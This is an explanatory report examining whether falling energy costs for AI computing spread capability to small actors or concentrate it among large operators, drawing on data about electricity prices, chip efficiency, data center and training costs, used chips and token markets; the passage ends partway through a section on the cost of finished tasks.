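# Does Cheaper Energy for Computing Spread AI Capability or Concentrate It?

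## What does cheaper energy for compute mean, and is it happening?

The energy cost of artificial intelligence (AI) is what operators pay for the electricity used to build and run AI models. It depends on the price of power, the efficiency of the chips and the amount of calculation each task requires. A lower cost could let small firms, researchers and poorer countries use or build AI that they could not afford before. It could also benefit the few companies that own large data centers more, since they buy the most power.

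### Compute, training and inference

Compute means processing capacity, or the number of operations a computer performs. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, one arithmetic step such as a multiplication. Training produces a model. Chips process a very large body of text or other data and adjust the model's parameters, the stored numbers that determine its output. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that a recent training run for a model at the highest level of capability takes about 10^26 operations, and a single chatbot answer about 10^14.

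Language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, read and write text in tokens, each roughly three-quarters of an English word. Developers usually charge businesses by the token.

Most of this computing takes place in data centers, buildings that house servers together with their power supply and cooling. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that US data centers used 192 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours) in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. It projects that their share will reach 11.8% in 2030, within a range of 9.5% to 15.3%. Much of this electricity goes to ordinary computing, such as video streaming and online banking. Worldwide, data centers for such services still used more than twice as much electricity in 2025 as those built for AI (Ritchie, *How much electricity does AI consume?*).

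### Three ways for the energy cost to fall

A simple product gives the energy cost of any AI task:

*energy cost of a task = electricity price × energy per operation × operations per task*

*How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates the energy needed for a 500-token answer from GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model. It assumes that the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token (its active parameters) and performs two operations per parameter, which makes 10^14 operations for the whole answer. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, but Epoch AI assumes that chips serving users reach only a tenth of that, so the answer occupies one chip for about a second. With its share of the server and cooling, the chip draws about 1,050 watts, which over one second is roughly 0.3 watt-hours (Wh). At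 10 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh), that electricity costs about 0.003 cents.

If the electricity price halves, the operator's bill halves but the computer uses as much energy as before. If a new chip does the same arithmetic with half the energy, both the bill and the load on the grid halve. Software can bring the same saving on an old chip, through a smaller model, a shorter answer or a method that skips some of the arithmetic. Chip and software savings overlap. For instance, better scheduling of requests can raise that one-tenth utilization without changing the chip or the model.

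Who benefits depends on the kind of saving. A low electricity price is tied to a site and a contract, so it benefits whoever runs a data center there. An efficient chip benefits those who can buy or rent one. A published software method costs little to copy, so it is the most accessible saving for small actors, meaning the firms, laboratories, public bodies and individuals that cannot pay for the largest training runs or data centers. However, developers keep many of their methods secret.

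Large operators also benefit from more efficient buildings. Engineers measure a data center's energy overhead as the ratio of its total energy use to the energy its computing equipment uses. The International Energy Agency's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) reports a ratio of about 1.1 to 1.2 at the best very large sites and 1.5 to 1.7 at older sites or those that ordinary companies run for themselves. Moving from 1.6 to 1.2 cuts total energy use by about a quarter. Cooling design and location largely fix the ratio at construction, so owners of older buildings cannot easily catch up.

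### Using, building and owning

Having AI capability can mean being able to use or build a model, or owning the computing capacity that runs it. Using a model requires a subscription or payment per token, or a suitable computer if the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters.

Building a leading model takes far more energy. Ritchie cites a reported 0.31 TWh for training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. That is about a trillion times the energy of the chatbot answer above, and it would cost $31 million at 10 cents per kWh. At the three developers for which Ostrovsky gives figures, final training runs accounted for less than a quarter of spending on research and development compute, and experiments and abandoned models took up much of the rest. As for owning capacity, the first phase of a data center that Meta expects to open by early 2028 will have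 a capacity of 1.7 gigawatts, about the peak demand of Seattle.

A fall in energy cost can change one of these without changing the others. A hospital that pays a tenth as much per request can use a model far more widely, but it still can't train one and still depends on whoever owns the servers.

Concentration here means the share of a market or resource that its few largest owners hold. Suppose ten companies own 100 units of compute, and the largest three own 70 of them. Energy then gets cheaper, and the largest three grow to 150 units while the other seven grow from 30 to 50. The smaller companies have two-thirds more compute than before, but the share of the largest three has risen from 70% to 75%. This outcome could correctly be described as cheap energy spreading capability or as cheap energy concentrating it.

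### Electricity is getting more expensive

In the United States, where companies are building most of the world's new data centers, power is getting more expensive. The US Energy Information Administration's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026) gives an average industrial price of 9.64 cents per kWh for August 2026, up 7.3% from a year earlier. Commercial customers paid 14.47 cents, up 4.3%. The agency has no separate category for data centers, so these are the nearest official figures.

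The rise began before this year. The industrial price went from 7.68 cents in March 2024 to 8.26 in March 2025 and 8.58 in March 2026, according to the series reproduced in Protein Report's *Monthly U.S. industrial electricity price*. Comparing the same month each year avoids the usual summer peak. After inflation, average US prices stayed roughly flat from the early 2000s to 2024. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Guevara, 2026) also dates the change to 2025, when household prices rose more than twice as fast as inflation after roughly matching it for several years.

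Fuel is an unlikely cause of this year's increase. The EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) puts the benchmark price of natural gas, which generates 40% of US electricity, at $3.48 per million British thermal units for 2026, slightly below the 2025 average. Retail prices also include the cost of the grid, and regulators adjust them slowly, so they can rise while the wholesale prices that generators receive fall. In July, *US wholesale power prices to decline 8% this summer* (Walton, 2026) reported that the EIA expected wholesale prices to fall over the summer, but industrial customers ended up paying more that season.

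Data centers also affect the price of electricity. *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026), a working paper of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, estimates how much they add to the wholesale price. It calculates the cost of producing another megawatt-hour (MWh) at each of the country's coal, gas and oil generating units, 3,368 of them in 2025, counting fuel, upkeep and pollution permits. For every hour and region, the model switches on the cheapest available units until supply meets demand, and the cost of the last unit sets the price. The data centers' effect is the difference between the price with observed demand and the price without their estimated consumption. Since nobody publishes how heavily data centers run, the paper repeats the calculation under four assumptions.

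They found that existing data centers had raised wholesale prices by 2% to 6% on average nationwide. The regional differences are large:

- In the region that covers Virginia and the Carolinas, home to the densest cluster of data centers in the country, the increase was about $5 per MWh, or more than 10%.
- In Texas, which has the second-largest amount of data center capacity, it was less than $1. Kay and colleagues attribute this to the state's rapid construction of new power supply.

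They projected that wholesale prices in 2028 would be about 20% higher than without data centers under a moderate build-out. They also projected a 50% increase if companies complete every proposed project and run it at full power, but considered this case highly improbable. Generation makes up about half of a retail bill, so the percentage increase for customers would be about half as large.

The projections come from a short-run model that includes power plants companies have already announced, but not others that high prices might attract, and that holds the flow of power between regions fixed. It also leaves out the cost of the grid. A utility spreads the cost of its lines and substations over every kWh it sells, so a large new customer can lower the average cost per kWh if there is spare capacity. That may be why a study from EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, found that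 data centers modestly reduced average retail rates between 2015 and 2024, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Have Data Centers Caused Electricity Rate Increases?* There was spare capacity in most of those years, but conditions now look tighter in some places. Wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest rose 76% in the year to early 2026. An independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of that rise to data centers, though some industry observers blame faulty demand forecasts instead.

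Where the price of electricity rises, it rises for everyone on the same grid. A university that runs a small cluster of chips in Virginia pays more because of the much larger data centers nearby.

Operators evidently give more weight to other things than to the price of energy, including fiber-optic routes, nearby cities and the wait for a grid connection. The Dallas study also estimates where data centers would be if operators had chosen sites purely to minimize the cost of generation. Texas would have had about 49% of US data center computing in 2024 and 2025, but its actual share was 12%. The region around Virginia would have had less than 1%, but its actual share was 39%.

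### Energy per operation and per request is falling

Chips' energy efficiency has improved much faster than energy prices have risen. The IEA estimates that leading AI processors have gained 30% to 40% in performance per watt each year over the past decade, although the gains are gradually slowing. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found a similar rate, a doubling every two years. A single generation can bring a larger jump. *The 1/W Law* (2026) compares Nvidia chips running the same open-weight model and gives 7.4 tokens per watt for the H100 and a projected 20.9 for the newer B200. But the B200 is rated at 1,000 watts and the H100 at 700, so a building full of new chips can need more electricity even though each token takes less.

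Software has probably contributed more. The IEA cites research finding that the compute needed for a given level of language model performance halved about every eight months. Running a finished model differently on the same chip also saves energy. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes energy per token as a standard measure, gathers results for mid-sized models on the H100. The conventional set-up took about 3.5 joules per token. Storing the model's numbers in 4 bits instead of 16 brought this down to 1.2, and compressing the model's memory of the text so far brought it to 1.1. The measurements come from different set-ups, so the threefold saving is approximate.

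Published estimates of the energy used by a whole request have fallen too. An older, widely repeated estimate put a ChatGPT query at 3 Wh, ten times the 0.3 Wh that Epoch AI calculated in 2025. Better chips and models explain part of that gap, but most of it exists because the older estimate assumed much longer questions and answers than is typical. Ostrovsky's figure for mid-2026 is higher than Epoch AI's, at 0.6 Wh, but it includes a share of the energy spent on developing the model.

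The best evidence of a trend is Google's measurement of its own service. Its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, announced in 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 Wh, and Google reported that energy per prompt had fallen 33-fold over twelve months. Mytton, in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, attributes a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to keeping the hardware busier, so very little of the saving required new chips and none of it came from cheaper power. These are one company's figures for its median prompt, and they don't show how much energy the heaviest requests use.

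Those heavy requests are becoming more common. An AI agent plans and carries out a task in many steps, calling a model repeatedly. Counting only the chips' electricity, the IEA estimates that a short text answer from a medium-sized model uses 0.05 Wh and an agent's task with extended reasoning uses about 50 Wh, a thousand times as much. In *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, Couch (2026) estimated the energy per token and applied it to the logs of his own sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Willison (2026) summarizes Couch's daily use as equivalent to about 4,400 typical queries, or about as much electricity as one run of a dishwasher.

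Chatbot questions account for a small part of AI's electricity use. Ten billion a day, at a high estimate of 1 Wh each, would use about 3.7 TWh a year, while AI-focused data centers used 155 TWh in 2025. Ritchie points out that companies do not disclose what the rest is used for. The fall in energy per text prompt is well documented, but nobody outside the companies can say whether other uses have become more efficient at the same rate.

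### How the price and the cost of a task move apart

With electricity prices up 7.3% and chips 30% to 40% more efficient, the energy cost of an operation is 17% to 23% lower than a year earlier. The energy cost of a fixed task falls much faster because software also reduces the number of operations it needs. The IEA estimates that energy per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. At that rate, the energy cost of a task would fall by almost 90% in a year, even with a 7.3% rise in electricity prices.

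Even the 50% price increase in the Dallas study's extreme scenario would cancel less than two years of progress in chips, but only for operators who keep buying new chips. A laboratory that runs the same chips for five years pays the whole increase, minus whatever it can save through better software.

Energy use can also rise while efficiency improves. Giving an agent a task instead of asking a short question uses perhaps a thousand times the energy, enough to cancel three years of efficiency gains at tenfold a year. Measured efficiency also depends on the unit. In tests on Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) found that longer answers used more energy per request but less per token, because the fixed energy of a request was spread over more tokens.

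The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The chips' efficiency has grown far more slowly, so operators need more electricity each year even though each task takes less. In regions with little spare supply, this helps push up the price of electricity.

People who accept all of these figures can still expect opposite results. One view is that lower costs let more actors take part. When a task takes a tenth of the energy it took a year ago, a small firm or a university can afford work that once needed a large company's budget. Open-weight models and published methods let it do some of that work on its own hardware.

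The rival expectation is that cheaper energy favors operators that are already large. An operator with 100,000 chips saves far more than one with ten, and it can spend the savings on more chips and scarce grid connections. If energy is a small part of AI's cost, cheaper energy will also do little for a newcomer who cannot afford the rest.

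## How much of the cost of AI is energy?

Electricity accounts for about 7% of the yearly cost of a large new AI data center in the United States. This fraction, called the energy share, is what the operator pays for power divided by the full cost of computing, with the cost of chips and buildings spread over their working lives. Even free electricity would lower the full cost by no more than the energy share. The share is lowest for operators with the newest chips and can exceed 80% for those running old chips that cost almost nothing.

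### A one-gigawatt data center

Epoch AI has modeled the yearly cost of a typical data center that a US hyperscaler owns and operates. Hyperscalers are the few companies, such as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, that build and run very large data centers. The modeled data center has 1 gigawatt (GW) of computing equipment, all Nvidia GB200 systems, and takes all its power from the grid. Its total cost of ownership is the year's running costs (such as electricity, maintenance, staff, water and taxes) plus a yearly charge for capital, which consists of servers, network equipment, the building, substations and fiber.

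To turn a purchase price into a yearly charge, Epoch AI multiplies it by a capital recovery factor. The standard formula is:

*factor = r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)*

Here r is the yearly return that investors expect and n is the number of years the asset lasts. The factor is 0.24 for servers and network equipment and 0.13 for buildings, which last longer. A billion dollars' worth of servers therefore adds $240 million to each year's cost, and a billion-dollar building adds $130 million. Land doesn't wear out, so its yearly cost in the model is only what the money could have earned elsewhere.

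The total comes to $8.5 million per megawatt, or about $8.5 billion a year for the whole site. Cooling and other overhead add 14% to the equipment's consumption, and the equipment runs at 71% of its capacity on average. Power costs 8.34 cents per kWh, which is the 2024 industrial price averaged over the states where companies are building data centers. The electricity bill is then:

*1,000 MW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours × $83.40 per MWh ≈ $590 million*

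Electricity is 7% of the total cost. Halving its price would save the operator about $295 million a year, or 3.5% of the total. The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions. Epoch AI gives the totals for servers that last three or seven years, and the last row changes only the price of electricity.

| Case | Total per year | Electricity | Energy share | Saving if the power price halves |
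| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | $8.5 billion | $0.59 billion | 7% | 3.5% |
| Servers last three years | $13 billion | $0.59 billion | 4.5% | 2.3% |
| Servers last seven years | $7 billion | $0.59 billion | 8.4% | 4.2% |
| Power at 20 cents per kWh | $9.3 billion | $1.42 billion | 15% | 7.6% |

The working life of the servers affects the cost far more than the power price does. The gap between the three-year and the seven-year case is $6 billion a year, ten times the electricity bill. Expensive power raises the energy share, but even at 20 cents per kWh, more than twice the baseline price, electricity is only 15% of the cost. Updating the 2024 price to the US industrial average for August 2026, 9.64 cents, would raise the bill to about $680 million and the share to 8%.

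More efficient chips would save more than cheaper power does. If chips did the same work with half the energy and cost no more to buy, the operator would halve its electricity bill and also need a smaller building, less cooling and fewer substations, because their costs depend on the number of megawatts. Energy's share of the cost therefore understates the value of efficiency, though servers would still make up most of the total.

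### Training a model

The energy share of training is similar. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) examined 41 models that were each among the ten most compute-intensive at release. They counted the value that hardware lost during a training run as part of the run's cost. They assumed that hardware loses about 28% of its value each year as better chips arrive, so a three-month run costs roughly 8% of the hardware's value. They estimated the electricity cost by multiplying the chips' running time by the servers' rated power, the fraction of that power typically drawn, the data center's energy overhead and the industrial electricity price.

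On average, AI chips made up 44% of the cost of the final training run, other server components 29%, the network between servers 17% and energy 9%. A 5% discount on all this hardware would have saved about as much as halving the price of electricity.

These percentages leave out staff, experiments and failed attempts. For four models (GPT-3, GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra), Cottier and colleagues also estimated the cost of the whole development:

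| Component | With staff's company shares | Without them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research staff | 29–49% | 19–33% |
| Computing hardware | 47–64% | 61–76% |
| Energy | 2–6% | 2–7% |

The estimates are rough. For a single model trained on Nvidia chips, the figure for hardware and energy could be off by a factor of three or four. The estimates also leave out the cost of the data center building and training data, and including these would make energy's share even smaller. All four models date from 2020 to 2023, and leading training budgets have grown several-fold since. But a larger run needs more chips as well as more power, so growth alone doesn't change energy's share much.

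Buying the hardware outright costs far more than using it for one training run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million in lost hardware value and energy, but that the hardware cost about $800 million to acquire. If energy made up an average share of the run's cost, it came to less than $4 million. A newcomer who wanted to own such a cluster would have had to raise about 200 times that energy cost before training anything.

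A more recent model gives a similar result. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s to train Grok 4. Each chip draws at most 700 watts. Other equipment doubles that, cooling and power losses add 20%, and actual consumption is about three-quarters of the peak, which gives the 0.31 TWh mentioned earlier. At a rent of roughly $2 per chip-hour, the run cost $490 million. Adding the hardware's lost value and the power instead gives the same total.

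At 8.34 cents per kWh, the price in the data center model, Grok 4's electricity would have cost $26 million, or 5.3% of the $490 million total. xAI's actual price is unknown, because its data center in Memphis ran mainly on mobile gas turbines at the time. Epoch AI's range for the power price goes up to 20 cents, which would raise electricity's share to about an eighth. The total excludes staff. If staff made up the same share of the full cost for Grok 4 as for the four older models, electricity at 8.34 cents would be 3% to 4% of that cost.

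### What cloud customers pay for

Most small actors rent their chips, so what matters to them is how far the rent depends on energy. *When we pay for AI cloud compute* (2025), an article on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, compares the hourly prices of 90 rental offers from five cloud companies: Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the European providers OVH and Scaleway. Its authors looked up the launch price of the chips in each offer, as a measure of capital cost, and the power rating of the hardware, as a measure of energy cost. The correlation with the rent was 0.9 for the launch price and 0.68 for the power rating. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise in perfect proportion.)

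The article concludes that the power rating is the slightly better predictor, which contradicts its own results. Even the lower figure of 0.68 exaggerates the role of energy, because an offer with eight chips would have a higher power rating, purchase price and rent than an offer with one chip even if electricity were free. A better test would compare offers with the same number of chips, or the same offer in places with different electricity prices.

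The article's example of a single chip is more useful. The V100, which Nvidia launched in 2017, and its processor together use about 2,825 kWh a year at full load. That electricity costs $423 at Virginia prices of about 15 cents per kWh. The large clouds charged $2 to $3 an hour for a V100, or at least $17,500 a year. Electricity was thus about 2% of what the customer paid, and a customer would hardly have noticed if its price had halved.

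### When the chip costs almost nothing

Energy is a much larger share of the cost for chips that have already earned back their purchase price. That price is a sunk cost, which the owner can't recover by switching the chips off, so a chip is worth running as long as it earns more than the cost of its power, cooling and upkeep.

The V100 has reached the point where electricity decides. In September 2026, the cheapest V100 on GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices*, a site that compares more than 35 providers, cost 5.3 cents an hour, about a fortieth of what the large clouds had charged a year before. An owner who rents out a V100 at that rate all year earns $464. If cooling adds 20% to the 2,825 kWh, the chip and its processor use 3,390 kWh. The owner's surplus then depends on the power price:

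| Electricity price per kWh | Power and cooling per year | Surplus per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.82 cents (half the US industrial average) | $163 | $301 |
| 9.64 cents (US industrial average, August 2026) | $327 | $137 |
| 14.47 cents (US commercial average, August 2026) | $490 | −$26 |

The break-even electricity price is 13.7 cents. Above that, the owner should switch the chip off, even if the chip was free. Halving the industrial electricity price more than doubles the owner's surplus, but it lowered costs by only 3.5% for the new data center in Epoch AI's model. The break-even price and the surplus assume that the chip is never idle and rents at the lowest rate on the market, so a real owner could do better or worse.

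Nvidia's RTX 3090, a gaming graphics card from 2020 that many people run AI models on, draws up to 350 watts. At the US commercial electricity price, powering the card alone costs up to 5.1 cents an hour, and households usually pay more. The cheapest RTX 3090 on GPUTable cost 3.9 cents an hour to rent, so a hobbyist or small office could spend less by renting a card than by powering their own. The people who offer cards at that price presumably have cheap electricity or run them well below full power.

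### Second-hand chips for small actors

If cheap power makes old chips worth running, it could give small actors computing capacity that large companies no longer want. In *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this by building a cluster of 128 V100 chips entirely from second-hand parts and running it for a year. A used V100 costs about $60, down from $10,000 at launch. The cluster would cost about $22,000 at March 2026 prices, compared with $600,000 for one new server with eight Nvidia B200 chips.

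The cluster worked, but it took skill to build. A model with 70 billion parameters is far too large for the memory of one V100, so the team wrote software that places successive layers on different chips and passes the results from each chip to the next. For long answers, the cluster produced about 2,500 tokens a second, a tenth of the B200 server's rate. The team recorded 58 faults over the year. Resets fixed 50 of them, and the other eight required replacing five processors, two network cards and only one AI chip.

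Cao and colleagues also calculated the cost per token, which shows how strongly the energy share depends on the price of the chip. With US power at 12 cents per kWh and five years of use, electricity makes up about 5% of the hardware and power cost of long answers from the 70-billion-parameter model on the B200. The share is about a quarter on a used A100, the Nvidia generation after the V100, and 86% on the V100.

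Whether the V100s are cheaper depends on the model and the power price. With a small model of 8 billion parameters and long prompts, they had the lowest cost per token at every power price in the study. With the 70-billion-parameter model and long prompts, they cost $0.24 per million tokens in the US over five years, while a used A100 cost $0.05. For long answers from the same model, they matched the A100's cost only at the low Chinese power price.

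The study probably underestimates the V100s' electricity bill. Its results imply that each chip draws about 72 watts in every test, but the Hugging Face article puts a V100 and its processor at about 320 watts under full load. If the V100s draw four times as much power as the study used, they are less cost-effective than the used A100 even on the small model at US power prices, and remain more cost-effective only where power is cheap. At 320 watts per chip, the cluster would use about 360,000 kWh a year. At 12 cents per kWh, that electricity would cost $43,000 a year, twice the price of the cluster.

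This makes cheap power essential for anyone who wants to use very old chips. A university or startup with surplus hydropower could run useful open-weight models on them, but it could not do much training, because the links between V100s are a third as fast as those between H100s and a single failure can set back a training run that lasts for weeks. Software support is ending too. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, notes that Nvidia dropped the V100's generation from its main programming platform in August 2025, eight years after launch. Large clouds have retired several generations of chips after seven to nine years, never because the chips had stopped working.

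Newer used chips, by contrast, rent for far more than their power costs. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) argued that rents for older chips had collapsed to little more than operating costs. It put December 2025 rents at $2.10 an hour for the H100 and $1.35 for the A100, and warned that a chip's value approaches zero once its power and cooling cost more than it can earn. The same mechanism applies to the V100, but the H100 was far from that point. In the Grok 4 estimate, an H100 uses about 1.26 kWh an hour, including its share of all other equipment. At 8.34 cents per kWh, that costs about 11 cents, or 5% of the rent. Power would have had to cost $1.67 per kWh to use up the whole rent.

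Princeton CITP also argued that where a data center can't get more electricity, an owner may replace an old chip that still makes money, because a newer one could earn several times as much from the same power. This argument doesn't depend on the price of power.

So far, though, companies have held on to older chips:

- SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, as demand for AI agents and open-weight models grew. Large AI developers renewed their contracts for old chips, which kept those chips off the market.
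- The hourly H100 price reached $3.28 on September 7, 2026, up 22% in a month, according to 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, a Korean news report.
- Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* found that customers were renting 90% of the A100s on offer in September 2026, up from 74% in March, even though the supply had grown by 13%.
- CoreWeave, a company that mainly rents out AI chips, has signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's launch, as Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports.

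Google, too, was still running its own seven- to eight-year-old AI chips at full capacity in late 2025, according to investment analysts quoted in Fortune (2025). Cheaper power makes old chips more profitable to run, so large operators have more reason to keep them longer and sell fewer of them. Cao and colleagues also point out that if many buyers copied their cluster, the price of used chips would rise and take away much of the advantage.

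A small actor who wants an H100 gains little from cheap power. A used one costs about $18,500. Running it for a year takes about 11,000 kWh, so halving a power price of 8.34 cents per kWh would save about $460. For chips of this age, access depends on the purchase price or the rent.

### Could the cost of AI fall to the cost of electricity?

In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that if the production of data centers became automated, the cost of intelligence would eventually fall to near the cost of electricity. Energy would then mainly determine what AI costs. He imagined robots that mine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to build more robots, chip plants and data centers.

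By his figure, an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh. A million queries would use about $28 of electricity at 8.34 cents per kWh. If electricity is 7% of the cost of computing, the full cost is about $400, so the prediction means that cost would fall from about $400 to not much more than $28.

In Epoch AI's data center, everything other than electricity costs about $7.9 billion a year. For electricity to make up half of the total, those other costs would have to fall by 93%, to $590 million, which is what the electricity costs. For it to make up 90%, they would have to fall by more than 99%. A lower power price makes the prediction harder to fulfill. If the price halved, the other costs would have to fall by 96% for electricity to make up half.

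On current trends, the ratio of energy cost to hardware cost stays roughly constant, because both fall at about the same rate per operation. The hardware price trend that Cottier and colleagues used implies that a dollar buys about 38% more computing each year, and energy efficiency has improved by 30% to 40% a year. For energy to become a much larger share of the cost, chips would have to get cheaper much faster than they become more efficient, and for many years.

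Some hardware has recently become more expensive. SemiAnalysis reported that contract prices for two common types of memory were four to five times as high in early 2026 as a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the memory, and some operators delayed or abandoned projects as a result.

Automation would also reduce only part of a chip's price. Cottier and colleagues estimated that an H100 costs about $5,300 to manufacture, excluding research and development. Its list price in 2024 was about $32,000, based on Cao and colleagues' comparison with their own cluster. If robots made the chip at no cost and the rest of the price stayed the same, buyers would save only a sixth. The rest pays for research, other companies' services and, above all, Nvidia's profit, which will shrink only if competitors can offer something as good or supply catches up with demand.

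The prediction could still come true in the long run. If several companies owned automated factories that made chips in very large numbers, competition could push chip prices down toward the cost of materials and energy. Chips would also have to stay in use for longer, since spreading a server's price over three years instead of seven more than doubles its yearly cost.

Even then, users could pay more for AI than it costs to produce. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* reports that in 2026 Altman described a future in which intelligence is a utility and "people buy it from us on a meter". A company that owned most of the automated data centers could produce AI for little more than the cost of its electricity and still charge much more.

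## Who gains when running AI models gets cheaper?

Most small users never train a model. They buy tokens from a company that has already paid for the training, chips and building, and they pay only for what they use. This arrangement is the best reason to expect cheaper computing to spread AI capability. A dental practice and a bank can use the same model at the same listed price, and neither needs a data center.

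A small firm can use AI models for a few dollars a month. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies OpenRouter, an online marketplace where software developers buy tokens from dozens of sellers. In 2025, buyers there paid on average about $1 per million tokens sent to a model and $2 to $4 per million tokens generated. At those prices, a firm pays $2 to $3 a month for 1,000 requests that each send 1,000 tokens and get 500 back.

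Open-weight models give small actors more independence. A clinic can run one on its own computer, so patient data never leaves the building. It can also rent one from any of several hosts and switch if the price rises. A closed model, whose developer keeps the parameters secret, is available only from that developer and its partners.

### Why token prices have fallen

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the median listed price fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026. Models also improved during that time, so the price of a fixed level of capability fell further.

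*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates how fast the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) fell between April 2024 and November 2025. It calculates cost by multiplying the number of tokens each model used to complete the benchmark by the lowest available price per token. Its main estimates cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. For these, the cost fell about fivefold a year on graduate-level science questions and almost twelvefold a year on competition mathematics.

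They used open-weight models to separate the causes. Anyone with enough chips can host such a model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it, and a fall in that price mostly reflects better technology. Hardware of a given performance gets about 30% cheaper each year. Taking this out leaves the contribution of better algorithms, which includes smaller models that match larger ones. Prices for all models together fell faster than for open-weight models alone, and Gundlach and colleagues attribute the difference to competition, which reduces sellers' profit margins. The yearly factors multiply:

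| Source of the fall | Science questions | Competition mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better algorithms and smaller models | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Total | 5.3 | 11.7 |

The part due to competition is the least certain. On the science questions, the 90% confidence interval is 2.4 to 11.5 for all models and 2.2 to 9.6 for open-weight ones, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Buyers also get the full reduction only if they keep switching to the best-value model. Across all open-weight models, good value or not, the cost of a given science score fell only 1.2-fold a year, and the data are consistent with no fall.

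Gundlach and colleagues don't estimate how much energy contributed to the fall in token prices. But energy is only about 7% of the cost of computing, so even free power could account for only a one-time fall of about 7%, compared with the 80% reduction in a fivefold fall. Power also became more expensive during the study. The US industrial price rose 7.6% in the year to March 2025, which would have added about 0.5% to the cost of computing.

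Lower energy use contributed a little to the fall in the cost of running models. More efficient chips cut the electricity bill for a given amount of computing by about a quarter each year, which lowers the full cost by about 2%. Better algorithms save electricity and chip time in the same proportion, so electricity makes up about 7 cents of every dollar they save.

Token prices lead to a similar conclusion. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) gathers measurements of 0.0001 to 0.002 Wh per token generated. A million tokens therefore take 0.1 to 2 kWh, which costs 0.8 to 17 cents at 8.34 cents per kWh. The paper also cites a fall in price from $60 to $0.06 per million tokens between 2021 and late 2024 for a fixed benchmark score. Even if the 2021 model used ten times as much energy as the top of that range, its electricity would have cost only $1.67 of the $60. Electricity is a larger share of the price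 for the cheapest tokens, about a seventh at 6 cents per million tokens and the lowest energy use in the range. Even then, halving the price of electricity would save only 0.4 cents per million tokens.

### More sellers, and cheaper models

Demirer and colleagues found a much steeper fall than Gundlach and colleagues did. The lowest price per token for a model as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell about a thousandfold in two years, whereas a tenfold fall each year would have totaled only a hundredfold. Demirer and colleagues included the rapid price cuts of 2023, and they measured the price per token rather than the cost of completing a test, so their figure doesn't count the extra tokens that newer models use.

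The number of sellers also grew. OpenRouter listed models from 43 creators at the start of 2025 and 85 by December. The number of inference providers, the companies that run models for customers, rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025. These totals include any that have since left the market. Almost all the growth came from open-weight models. Of the 85 creators, 75 released open-weight models, while the number of creators of closed models stayed at ten from April onward. At least ten competing providers hosted each of the 14 most widely available open-weight models. Capability did spread, but mainly in adapting and hosting models, and a new provider may still rent its chips from a hyperscaler.

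Open-weight models cost almost 90% less than closed models with the same benchmark performance. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, the version Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026, gives the same discount and the same thousandfold fall. Yet most buyers chose closed models. The 2025 paper's introduction puts the open-weight share consistently below 30% of tokens, but its weekly figures show that share rising from about 25% in January to 45% in August and returning to 25% by December.

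The average price that buyers paid per token barely changed during 2025, because they moved to better models as those became affordable. The median token came from a model scoring 0.30 on a combined benchmark index in January, and from one scoring 0.44 by the end of the year. Sellers of closed models also tend to release new versions at the old version's price. Customers therefore got more capable AI for the same money, and only those content with last year's capability saw their bills fall.

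Many of OpenRouter's customers are young software companies, and programming accounts for nearly half of recent use, so its customers are not typical small businesses. Demirer and colleagues checked many of their findings against records from Microsoft's Azure cloud, whose customers probably include more established firms, but Azure offered a narrower choice of models.

### The cost of a finished task

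A customer who wants a working program or a correct tax form cares about the cost of the result:

*cost of a finished task = price per token × tokens per attempt × attempts per success*

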